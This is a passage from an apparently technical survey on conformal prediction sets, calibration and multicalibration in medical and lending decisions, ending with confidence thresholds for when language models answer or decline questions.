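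Coverage differed between the displays in this experiment, so we cannot separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the sets' varying size. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) assigned each of 450 people to one of three tasks and gave them either no help, the model's top three labels, or conformal sets with almost the same coverage as the top three. The tasks were to identify an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, and the type of thing that a name in a sentence refers to.

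People were more accurate with sets than with the top three labels on every task, and the differences were statistically significant. The last two columns give the improvement, measured in standard deviations of participants' accuracy.

| Task | Coverage of sets | Coverage of top three | Average set size | Gain over top three | Gain over no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.1% | 95.0% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
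| Emotions | 91.8% | 94.4% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Names | 98.2% | 98.3% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The top three labels contained the right answer slightly more often than the prediction sets did, so coverage cannot explain why people did better with the sets. The sets were smaller on average, and people could judge the model's uncertainty from their size. People gained most when the set contained a single label. In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues kept the target coverage the same but used a less efficient method that raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, not far above the 55.4% that people achieved with the top three labels.

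Coverage is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the final decision, as the emotion task shows. The sets contained the right answer 92% of the time, and people chose a label from the set 92% of the time, yet they were right only 59% of the time. The model's top guess alone was right 67% of the time. It was also more accurate than people with sets on the name task, but not on the object task. If accuracy were the only aim, it would be best to let the model make the decision in the emotion and name tasks.

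### Equal coverage can widen the gap between groups

If coverage is lower for one group of people than for another, the obvious correction is to give each group its own cutoff. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* with 600 participants, who each made 50 judgments. Participants identified someone's occupation from a photograph or biography, or someone's emotion from a voice recording. They had either no help, sets with 90% coverage overall, sets with 90% coverage in each group of people judged, or sets from a non-conformal method.

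The table compares the groups under the two kinds of conformal set. The ratio in the last column measures how unequally the sets helped the groups. The researchers divided each group's odds of a correct answer with sets by its odds with no help, then divided the largest result by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means that sets helped every group equally.

| Task and groups | Sets | Largest gap in coverage (points) | Largest gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
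|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | Overall coverage | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Equal coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | Overall coverage | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Equal coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices, by gender | Overall coverage | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Equal coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage made the benefits less equal on all three tasks. To raise coverage for a group on which the model is less accurate, the method has to add labels to that group's sets, and larger sets help people less. With equal coverage, sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for photographs of younger people, but lowered them by 9% for photographs of older people (the second figure was not statistically significant). Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising the size of the sets instead.

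That advice fits tasks where every wrong answer is equally bad and the reader must choose one label. A doctor who uses the set to decide which dangerous conditions to test for may prefer a larger set with higher coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) illustrates the difference with two simulated readers. One always recognises the right label if it is in the set, and the other picks a label from the set at random. With a ten-label set that has 95% coverage, the first reader is right 95% of the time and the second 9.5%. With a two-label set that has 80% coverage, the first is right 80% of the time and the second 40%.

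The best coverage level therefore depends on who uses the prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) presents a method that requires an expert to choose from the set. The method adjusts coverage, rather than treating it as a guarantee to the user, to find the level at which the expert is most accurate.

The participants in the experiments above were members of the public doing everyday tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about specialists. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* is closer to medical practice. It compares conformal sets with the sets of labels that several experts gave the same images. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class, but they often included classes that the experts thought unlikely.

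### What a set leaves out

The skin-lesion section described a doctor who loses 10 by leaving a melanoma and 1 by removing a harmless lesion. For this doctor, removal is better when the probability of melanoma exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If the model gives a lesion a 75% probability of being a mole, 20% of being a melanoma and 5% of being a keratosis, the clinic's cutoff of 25% produces the set {mole}. A doctor who relies only on the set leaves the lesion, with an expected loss of 2 if the probabilities are right, compared with 0.8 for removing it. The sets may have exactly the promised coverage, but their cutoff doesn't depend on the doctor's losses.

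Hullman and colleagues object more generally that a prediction set does not show which of its labels are more likely, so someone who wants the lowest average loss has no single best way to use it. In their example, conditions A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% set contains B and C. The guarantee does not tell a reader whether to divide the 95% in proportion to the priors, giving 63% to B and 32% to C, or to treat B and C as equally likely. A reader who knew how often each condition had followed each possible set could work out the right probabilities, but with many labels there are too many possible sets to learn this from experience.

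This person can decide well by following calibrated probabilities, as with the rain forecasts, provided they have no relevant information that the model lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient may do worse by following a calibrated forecast than by trusting their own judgment, because the forecast is calibrated only with respect to the information the model has. Hullman and colleagues add that when the person has no extra information, automation should give the best decisions, so the strongest argument for showing people probabilities applies when there is least reason to involve a person.

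### The case for sets when the aim is a safe result

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) defends prediction sets for people who want the best result they can count on with a chosen probability, such as 95%, rather than the best average result. Such a person finds each action's worst loss within the set, then takes the action whose worst loss is smallest. With the set {mole, melanoma} and the losses above, the worst loss is 10 for leaving the lesion and 1 for removing it, so the doctor removes it.

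Simeone gives a short proof that a set can be enough for this aim. If the set contains the true outcome with 95% probability, the loss exceeds the worst case within the set at most 5% of the time, so the worst-case rule always gives a valid guarantee. The best possible guarantee comes from the action that someone who knew all the probabilities would choose for this aim. All the outcomes for which that action's loss stays within the guaranteed level form a set with at least 95% coverage, and applying the worst-case rule to that set gives the same guarantee.

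The set in the second step depends on the losses, so a generic conformal set may give a valid guarantee that is much weaker than necessary. Kiyani and colleagues therefore propose Risk-Averse Calibration, an algorithm that uses any model's predictions to build sets for a stated utility function. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it gave a better trade-off between safety and utility than existing conformal methods. They also prove that if a person knows only that the sets have the stated average coverage, the worst-case rule is the best response to the least favourable data. This average coverage may not hold for the cases on which someone uses the model, as in the example with easy and hard patients.

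The two papers are compatible because they concern people with different aims. The case for sets also assumes that the person has stated their losses and will act on the set alone. Hullman and colleagues accept that aiming for a safe result may be reasonable in some medical decisions.

### Losses outside the set

This kind of aim doesn't account for how bad the remaining 5% of outcomes are, which was also the weakness of VaR. Suppose a 95% set is {mole}, and the loss from missing a melanoma rises from 10 to 100. The worst-case rule still leads to leaving the lesion, because mole is the only diagnosis in the set and leaving a mole has zero loss.

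Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, look for the action with the lowest average loss when all the doctor knows is that the set contains the true diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α. In the least favourable case, the truth is the worst diagnosis inside the set with probability 1 − α and the worst one outside it with probability α. If L_in and L_out are an action's losses in these two cases, its expected loss can be as high as

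L_in + α × max(L_out − L_in, 0).

This is 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5 for leaving the lesion and 1 for removing it, so the doctor should remove it. If the loss from a missed melanoma were 10 instead of 100, the figure for leaving the lesion would be 0.5, and the doctor should leave it. The advice changes at a loss of 20.

Calibrated probabilities could still lead to better decisions. If the probability of melanoma is only 0.1% and missing one carries a loss of 100, leaving the lesion has an expected loss of only 0.1. The doctor with the set removes it unnecessarily, because the set shows only that the diagnoses outside it have a combined probability of at most 5%.

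The formula assumes that coverage holds for each patient. Wang and Dobriban's practical algorithm, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction, guarantees coverage only on average, but in their tests on medical diagnosis it led to fewer critical mistakes than the worst-case rule, particularly when errors outside the set had serious consequences.

All these rules assume that the action does not change the outcome, which is true of a diagnosis but not of a heart attack that a statin might prevent. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) handles cases where it does with a separate set of likely outcomes for each action. A cautious doctor would compare the worst outcome in the set for "statin" with the worst in the set for "no statin".

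### Guaranteeing a chosen loss instead of coverage

A prediction set either contains the true label or misses it, but in some tasks a prediction can be partly right. For example, a model that marks suspicious areas on a scan may find only some of the tumours. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) lets the user choose a loss between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of tumours missed, and guarantees that the average loss stays below a limit α.

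The model marks every area whose score is above a threshold, so a lower threshold marks more of the scan and can only reduce the loss. With n held-out scans, the method picks the highest threshold for which

(sum of the losses on the held-out scans + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the largest possible loss on the new scan. With 99 held-out scans and a limit of 10%, the losses can total at most 9, an average of 9.1%. If the new scan is exchangeable with the others, its expected loss is then at most 10%. Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. For the nine lesions and α = 0.2, the formula allows one miss, which gives the same cutoff of 0.75 as before.

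The choice of loss needs care because the guarantee still applies only to the average loss. Suppose a clinic assigns a loss of 1 to a set that omits a melanoma and 0 to any other set, and limits the average loss to 1%. If 2% of patients have a melanoma, the method may omit half of the melanomas and still meet this limit. To limit the share of melanomas missed, the clinic should calibrate on melanoma patients alone.

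The method also requires a loss that never rises as the sets grow. A loss that measures a reader's mistakes can violate this, because people in the experiments often did worse with longer lists. The paper proves that when this requirement fails, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the limit. One remedy is to replace each loss with the largest loss at the same threshold or any more cautious one, but this can make the method far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the original method still works approximately if the held-out sample is large compared with the number of thresholds considered. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives the guarantee from stability, meaning roughly that one extra held-out case barely affects the result. In principle, a hospital with enough records of doctors' decisions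 could therefore control the doctors' error rate directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume that decisions do not affect which cases arrive later.

Other recent methods set stricter limits for the errors that matter most. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) allows an error rate of 1% for critical findings and 10% for the rest. Evidence for a 1% limit is hard to collect because severe cases are rare. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) builds sets and actions that target severe errors, then tests whether the data support a claim about how often these errors occur. It certified an overall error rate of 5% on collections of COVID-19 and skin-lesion images, but could not certify 1% in any of its three medical settings, which had too few severe cases to support that limit even with no observed errors.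 For a single claim at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 59 severe cases without an error to support a limit of 5%, and 299 for a limit of 1%. Testing several claims at once, as the paper does, raises both numbers.

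## Lending: group and individual calibration

A doctor who consults a model mainly about hard cases changes the mix of patients, and the model's average coverage no longer applies. Loan applicants also change the mix, because the people whose creditworthiness a bank overestimates gain the most by applying to that bank.

Suppose a bank gains 1 from a loan to a qualified customer and loses 3 on a loan to an unqualified one. It should lend when the chance that a customer is unqualified is at most 25%. Its model gives each of 1,000 people a 20% chance of being unqualified, which is right on average, but the true rate is 5% for half of them and 35% for the other half. If all 1,000 apply, the bank lends to all of them, gaining 800 and losing 600. If the safer half finds cheaper loans elsewhere and only the riskier half applies, the model still gives each applicant a 20% chance of being unqualified,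 so the bank lends to all 500, gaining 325 and losing 525.

Zhao and colleagues study a bank with these gains and losses in their work on randomized forecasts. The bank predicts a distribution for each customer's credit score and lends if the predicted chance of a score below some minimum is at most 25%. If the only applicants are people the bank approves by mistake, it loses 3 on each loan.

They state that with coverage calibration and a random sample of applicants, at most 25% of approvals go to unqualified customers, but the definition only guarantees that mistaken approvals make up at most 25% of applications. An unqualified customer who gets a loan has a score below the 25% quantile of the bank's forecast, and 25% of all applicants have such scores. If the bank approves half of its applicants, as many as half of those approvals could be mistakes.

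### From average to individual calibration

Zhao and colleagues rank four calibration guarantees by strength. All four use the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the predicted probability of an outcome no higher than the actual one. Each guarantee requires the PIT to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but over a different set of cases.

| Kind of calibration | The PIT must be uniform | Can a deterministic model guarantee it? |
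|---|---|---|
| Average (coverage) | Over all applicants together | Yes |
| Group | Within each of several named groups | Yes |
| Adversarial group | Within every group above a certain size | No |
| Individual | For each input separately | No |

"Adversarial" means that an opponent may choose the group after seeing the forecasts, much as strategic applicants do. Individual calibration implies adversarial calibration, but approximate individual calibration gives small groups only weak protection. Let the error be the average gap between the cumulative distribution of the PIT and that of a uniform variable. If this error is at most ε for all but a fraction δ of individuals, it is at most ε + δ/s in any group with share s of the population. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.12 for a group of 10%. For a group of 2% it is 0.52, which guarantees nothing because the error cannot exceed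 0.5.

### Why data cannot verify individual calibration

The proof by Zhao and colleagues compares two imaginary worlds. In the first, people with identical applications can have different credit scores, and the model predicts the right distribution of scores for every application. In the second, everyone with the same application has the same score, drawn at random from that application's distribution in the first world.

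If applications are so detailed that no two in the data are identical, an analyst cannot tell from the data which world they came from. Any test that passes the model in the first world with some probability must therefore pass it at least as often in some version of the second. But in the second world each score is certain, while the model spreads its probability over many scores, so its error is at least 0.25 for every applicant. No training method can guarantee individual calibration either, because the guarantee would serve as a test.

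The same argument rules out a test for adversarial group calibration. In the second world, an opponent can split people into those whose score is above the forecast median and everyone else. One of these groups contains at least half of the population, and all its errors are in the same direction.

Prediction intervals have a similar limit. A method that guarantees 95% coverage for each individual input, whatever the distribution of the data, must produce intervals of infinite average length when inputs never repeat. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) reviews proofs of this by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman.

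Barber and colleagues then relax the requirement to 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude solution is to use intervals with 99.5% coverage overall. These miss 0.5% of outcomes, so even if all the misses fall in one group of 10%, its miss rate is only 5%. The intervals are very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the data. They get more useful intervals by guaranteeing coverage only for certain groups, such as people with similar characteristics, though the intervals widen as the family of groups becomes more complex. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the average and median outcome at a given input, so a lender who needs only an expected repayment faces a similar problem.

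A lender could assume that similar applicants have similar outcomes. Zhao and colleagues object that such assumptions are usually hard to verify and become less useful as the number of inputs grows.

### Randomized forecasts

Their alternative is a model that can give different answers to the same input. For each applicant, the bank draws a random number r between 0 and 1, and the model produces a distribution F that depends on both the application x and r. The goal is

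F_{x,r}(y) = r,

where y is the applicant's actual score. The forecast should therefore place the actual score at its own r-quantile. For a score of 600 and a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 50, r = 0.3 requires a mean of 626 and r = 0.9 requires a mean of 536. The forecast is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, in such a way that the PIT is uniform for this one applicant.

This condition is easy to check, unlike individual calibration, because it needs only one score and one r per applicant. The analyst counts how often F(y) differs from r by more than some tolerance. With 1,000 applicants, the true rate of such differences is at most about four percentage points above the observed rate, with 95% confidence. The resulting guarantee for individuals is looser. For example, if 1% of cases are off by more than 0.05, the calibration error is at most 0.15 for about 90% of inputs.

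A useless model can also meet the condition. If its forecasts have an enormous standard deviation and a mean that shifts with r, every plausible score is close to the r-quantile. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a neural network to minimize a weighted sum:

(1 − α) × average of |F_{x,r}(y) − r| + α × average of −log f_{x,r}(y),

where f is the predicted density. The first term enforces calibration, and the second rewards forecasts concentrated near the actual outcome. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training.

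They first tried this on a public data set of US communities, where the task was to predict crime rates from features such as racial composition. They measured calibration error in the worst group containing 20% of the test cases, and in the worst of many interpretable groups, such as communities above the median on one or two features. A smaller α almost always reduced both errors, even though training did not use the groups, but it also made the forecasts less sharp. Standard recalibration after training improved average calibration but barely improved it in the worst groups.

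Under ordinary training, communities with an above-median share of Black residents were among the least calibrated groups. With α = 0.1, calibration was worst for densely populated communities and those with a low share of drug officers. After recalibration, a group defined by immigration was among the least calibrated in both versions.

### The simulated bank

For the lending simulation, Zhao and colleagues used a public data set that records whether borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments. Their method needs a numerical outcome, so they trained a classifier on these records and used its predicted probability, plus a little noise, as each customer's credit score. Strategic customers knew their own scores, used earlier customers' results to learn who gained by applying, and applied only if they expected to gain.

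The bank did worse with forecasts trained for individual calibration than with ordinary ones when customers applied at random, but better when customers were strategic.

The condition F(y) = r explains the second result. Under a deterministic model, an unqualified customer with an overrated application gets a loan every time. Under the randomized model, approval requires the minimum score to be at or below the forecast's 25% quantile. An unqualified customer's score is below that minimum, so approval requires F(y), and therefore r, to be at most 0.25. The bank's expected loss on this customer falls from 3 to at most 0.75, and if such customers lose something when they are rejected, many will not apply.

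This protects the bank even against applicants who know things that are not on the form. Suppose a perfect deterministic model gives everyone with a certain application a 20% chance of being unqualified. If only the unqualified fifth apply, the bank approves them all. The randomized model would approve at most a quarter of them.

But the 25% limit, as before, is on mistaken approvals as a share of all applications. Zhao and colleagues go too far when they say that at most 25% of approvals will be mistaken, whoever applies. If only unqualified people apply, every approval is a mistake. The bank also has to keep each customer's r the same across applications. Otherwise, someone with a 25% chance of approval per attempt would have a 76% chance of at least one approval in five attempts.

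### The price of randomization

Individual calibration guarantees less for a randomized model than for a deterministic one. A deterministic model that achieved it would give the true distribution for each application. A randomized forecast is right only over repeated draws of r, and an applicant who receives one forecast can't tell whether it is too high or too low. Averaging several forecasts for the same person would remove the randomness, but Zhao and colleagues note that it would also destroy the calibration.

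How much sharpness a forecast loses depends on how closely the inputs determine the outcome. Suppose two people with identical applications have scores of 500 and 700. They receive the same forecast, which must place both scores near its r-quantile. For r = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05, a normal forecast centred on 600 needs a standard deviation of about 800, while the scores have a standard deviation of 100.

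Zhao and colleagues therefore consider their method most useful when the inputs almost determine the outcome. Their simulation was a favourable case because a classifier had computed the credit scores from the inputs. Whether a real borrower repays also depends on later events, such as illness or job loss. Repayment is also often a yes/no outcome, and they leave extending the method to such outcomes for future work.

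Some lenders will also object to the lottery. Two people with identical applications can receive different forecasts, and the only reason the bank could give for approving one and refusing the other is a random number.

### Multicalibration

A lender that wants a deterministic model can instead require calibration in a very large number of groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) motivates this with the example of a disadvantaged community whose members are, on average, unlikely to repay a mortgage. If a lender assigned every member the community's average repayment probability, its forecasts would be calibrated within the community, but members who could repay would be unable to get a loan.

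Multicalibration requires, with an allowance for a small fraction of each group, that

|E[Y | X in S, f(X) = p] − p| ≤ α

for every group S in a chosen family and every forecast p. (Here α is the allowed error.) The groups can overlap. With 50 yes/no attributes, for example, the family could consist of the 3.7 million groups that share particular values of four attributes. If four attributes identify the community members who are likely to repay, the lender can no longer give them the community's average.

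The algorithm corrects one error at a time:

1. Start with a forecast of 50% for everyone.
2. Search for a group in which the people with some forecast p have an observed frequency that differs from p by more than α.
3. Add the difference to those people's forecasts, and return to step 2.
4. Stop when no such group remains.

As in the algorithm for decision calibration, every correction lowers the average squared error, so the process must end. A correction that changes the forecasts for a share w of the population by d lowers the error by w × d². Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show that enforcing multicalibration on an existing model barely reduces its accuracy, and that any large change to its forecasts is an improvement.

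The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups but rises steeply with precision. In the bound from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, halving the allowed error α multiplies the number of cases by about 45. The search in step 2 can also be slow. They prove that a search that was fast for every family of groups would solve a learning problem that computer scientists consider notoriously hard. In a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman doubts that multicalibration is as practical as some theorists suggest, noting that it has far fewer empirical results behind it than conformal prediction. Medical statisticians who call strong calibration utopian have similar worries about data.

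When multicalibration is feasible, it has benefits beyond fairness. Gopalan and Hu report that if the family of groups is rich enough, one multicalibrated model can serve users with many different loss functions, performing about as well on each loss as the best model for that loss in a benchmark class.

Calibration within each group does not equalize every kind of error. If 20% of one group and 40% of another default, and no available information separates people within either group, the right forecasts are 20% and 40%. Among borrowers who repay, those in the second group will then have had a higher predicted risk. A model could remove that gap, but except in special cases, a model calibrated in both groups cannot give them equal average forecasts both among people who repay and among people who default.

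Multicalibration also can't correct for missing or unfair data. A bank that has made few loans in a community has little data on who repays there. The calibration guarantee holds for the bank's applicants if they form one of the groups the model was calibrated for, but it doesn't cover people who apply because of something the bank can't see, such as an expected layoff.

### A test that an auditor can run

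Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe what such a model achieves in terms of an audit. The auditor receives the record of a past applicant with either the real outcome or one that a computer drew at random using the model's probability, and tries to tell which it is. Write Y for the real outcome, Ỹ for the simulated one and A for the auditor's procedure, which outputs 1 or 0. The model passes if

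|P(A(X, Y) = 1) − P(A(X, Ỹ) = 1)| ≤ ε

for every procedure in a chosen family. The strength of the test depends on what else the auditor can use:

- **Records and outcomes only.** Passing is equivalent to having the right average forecast in each of a related family of groups.
- **The model's forecasts for those records.** Passing is equivalent to multicalibration for a related family of groups.
- **Queries.** The auditor can also ask for the model's forecast for any other applicant, real or invented.
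- **The model's code.** The auditor can examine how the model computes its forecasts.

Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions, that a model may have to be far more complex than its auditors to pass the last two tests. They present this as a scientific reason to let auditors query court risk tools instead of seeing only past predictions.

A model can pass without finding each person's true probability. Suppose half of all applicants are certain to repay and half are certain to default, but no efficient procedure can tell them apart. A forecast of 50% for everyone then passes, even though each applicant's true probability of repaying is either 0% or 100%.

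### When two good models disagree

Several models can be calibrated, and even multicalibrated for the same groups, and still give the same person different predictions. Each row of the table represents a quarter of a bank's applicants. The first model uses only employment, and the second uses only region.

| Applicants | First model | Second model | True default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, safer region | 10% | 10% | 5% |
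| Steady job, riskier region | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| No steady job, safer region | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| No steady job, riskier region | 30% | 30% | 45% |

Both models are calibrated and equally accurate. But if the bank lends when the predicted default risk is at most 25%, applicants in the second row get a loan under the first model but not under the second.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how to use such a disagreement to improve the models. The procedure finds a large group in which one model's forecasts are consistently higher than the other's, measures the actual frequency, and corrects the model that is further off. This changes the second model's forecast in the second row and the first model's forecast in the third row, both from 30% to 15%. The models now differ by at most five percentage points, and the procedure stops if that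 is close enough.

Every correction reduces squared error, so if two models disagree substantially about many people, at least one of them can be improved. Roth and colleagues explain that multiplicity appears in practice because developers restrict themselves to one type of model, while a reconciled model can be of a different type. The procedure needs only a modest amount of data, however complex the models are.

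But it guarantees only that the models will largely agree, and they can agree on a wrong forecast. In the example, both models still forecast 10% for the first row and 30% for the last, where the true rates are 5% and 45%. The models may also still disagree about some applicants. If these make up 1% of the total, Roth and colleagues suggest that a lender could afford to send their cases to a panel of experts or use the more favourable forecast.

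Reconciling two models' forecasts can lead to worse decisions. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) gives an example that also applies to loans. Half of the applicants never default and half always do, and the bank refuses anyone whose forecast chance of default is above 50%. One model gives the safe applicants 40% and the others 20%, so the bank approves everyone and is wrong about half. A second model gives them 60% and 40%. The second model's forecasts are higher for everyone and correct on average, so the reconciliation procedure raises all of the first model's forecasts by 20 points. The first model's mean squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.36, but the bank now refuses all the safe applicants and lends to all the others.

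Du and colleagues' algorithm corrects for this by applying decision calibration for a stated set of losses after it reconciles the forecasts. The two models then agree on both the probabilities and the best action for almost everyone. In their experiments, this led to lower losses than reconciling the probabilities alone.

### The reference class problem

The applicant with a steady job in the riskier region belongs to several groups with different default rates. The rate is 10% among people with steady jobs, 30% among people in that region, and 15% among people with both characteristics. Grouping people by age or existing debts would give further rates. All of these rates can be correct, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem.

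Using every available detail does not solve the problem. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. As the description of Sam becomes more detailed, fewer people match it, until only Sam is left. There is little evidence that the frequency of death among them settles down as detail is added. With enough detail it might even become 0 or 1, as the probability of heads might for someone who knew the position and speed of every molecule involved in a coin toss.

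Dawid also tries the opposite approach, starting with forecasts for individuals and requiring them to be calibrated on every subset that someone could select using the same information. He had proved in 1982 that any two sets of forecasts that meet this condition must converge. But the condition applies only in the limit, so it would still hold if the forecasts for any finite number of people were changed, and it therefore does not define a true probability for each individual. There is also no general method for computing such forecasts, and they change when the available information does. Dawid concludes that there are no objective individual risks for a forecast to match.

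Individual calibration also depends on what information the bank collects. It requires the model to predict the right distribution of outcomes for people with input x, so if the bank adds a question to its application form, the right distribution for the same person can change.

Dawid would keep risk assessment. He suggests that forecasters can restrict themselves to a few characteristics, which a statute could specify. The forecasts would be less specific to the person but easier to test.

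This problem came before Wisconsin's supreme court in a criminal case, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The sentencing judge had consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales, and the judge cited this, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to an individualized sentence, and that he could not challenge their accuracy because the company kept its method secret.

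The court upheld the sentence because other factors independently supported it, but it limited the use of the scores and required a written warning with them. It stated that COMPAS makes predictions by comparing a person with a similar group, and does not predict the specific likelihood that an individual will reoffend. An expert witness for Loomis had testified that judges did not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. A court could settle that objection by asking how well calibrated the scores are among Wisconsin defendants and within groups that resemble the defendant's, but no data set could show whether a probability was right for Loomis himself.

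## Language models that can decline to answer

Roth and colleagues suggested that a lender send applicants to a panel of experts when two models still disagree about them. Similarly, a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write "I don't know" instead of answering a question, or the software around it can pass the question to a person or a more expensive model. The best choice depends on how likely the model's answer is to be right. The model's confidence is therefore a forecast of a yes/no event, and as in the umbrella example, the best choice changes when the forecast crosses a threshold.

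### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, for some t between 0 and 1. If the answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t, so the model should answer only then. A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

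In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose that the instructions for each test question state a confidence threshold, t, and the penalty for a wrong answer. (They misprint the penalty for a threshold of 75% as 2; it should be 3.) A model then gets the best score it can at every t if it answers when it is more than t likely to be right and declines otherwise. They call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it without asking the model for a probability, by raising t and measuring how the rates of right and wrong answers change.

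Most tests in effect set t to zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.08 points.

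A model that can refer questions to an expert may need a higher confidence before it should answer for itself. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining earns 0. If the expert is right 95% of the time and each referral deducts 0.5 points, referral earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.3 points on average, which is better than declining. A model with confidence p earns (p − 0.75)/0.25 on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is above 82.5%. If each referral deducted more than 0.8 points, declining would be better than referring. The same calculation works for referral to a more expensive model, provided that model's accuracy is measured on the questions it would receive, which are probably harder than average. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, estimates that a large language model can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision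 as a small specialised one, so the deduction for referral can matter a great deal.

### Calibration and discrimination do different jobs

The rule compares p with t, but the model has only an estimate of p. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (2026) shows what can go wrong, using the example of an image classifier that is right half the time. The table gives four ways of scoring its confidence. The last three split the images in half and assign high confidence to one half and low confidence to the other. AUROC is the C statistic from the statin study, here the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half.

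| Confidence | True accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on answered cases, cutoff 50% | Same, with the cutoff set from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% or 40% | 60% or 40% | 0 | 0.6 | 60% | 60% |
| 80% or 20% | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| 90% or 70% | 80% or 20% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 50% | 80% |

The first score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which images to decline, like the rain forecaster who always announces the average chance of rain. The third score is also calibrated, and the classifier can use it to raise its accuracy from 50% to 80% by answering only the images that have a confidence of 80%.

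The fourth score is badly overconfident but ranks the images in the same order as the third. Someone who wanted 80% accuracy and believed these numbers would answer every case, because the average confidence is 80%, and would be right half the time. Someone with a sample of labelled images would see that the classifier is right on 80% of one half and 20% of the other, put the cutoff between 70% and 90%, and do as well as with the calibrated score. This holds for any distortion that preserves the order of the cases, because every cutoff on the distorted score selects the same cases as some cutoff on the original. However, estimating an accuracy of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 labelled cases that the classifier has answered.

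A developer with enough labels and one fixed cutoff therefore needs good discrimination, and calibration adds nothing. Calibration matters when nobody has labels for the questions users will ask, or when the penalty changes from one request to the next. It also matters when users see the model's confidence, because each user has their own threshold, as people do when they use a weather forecast. Calibrated confidence also lets a provider estimate the model's overall accuracy on new questions without checking any answers.

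According to ICLR Blogposts, much of the confusion between calibration and discrimination comes from a 2017 paper on neural networks, in which Guo and colleagues justified calibration with the example of handing low-confidence diagnoses to doctors. How well that works depends mostly on discrimination.

Calibration error also doesn't measure how often a model misleads people. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always states 0% confidence has zero calibration error if its answers are always wrong, and the largest possible calibration error if they are always right.

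### What the confidence is a probability of

A developer can get a confidence score from a language model in several ways, but most of them estimate the probability of something other than the answer being correct.

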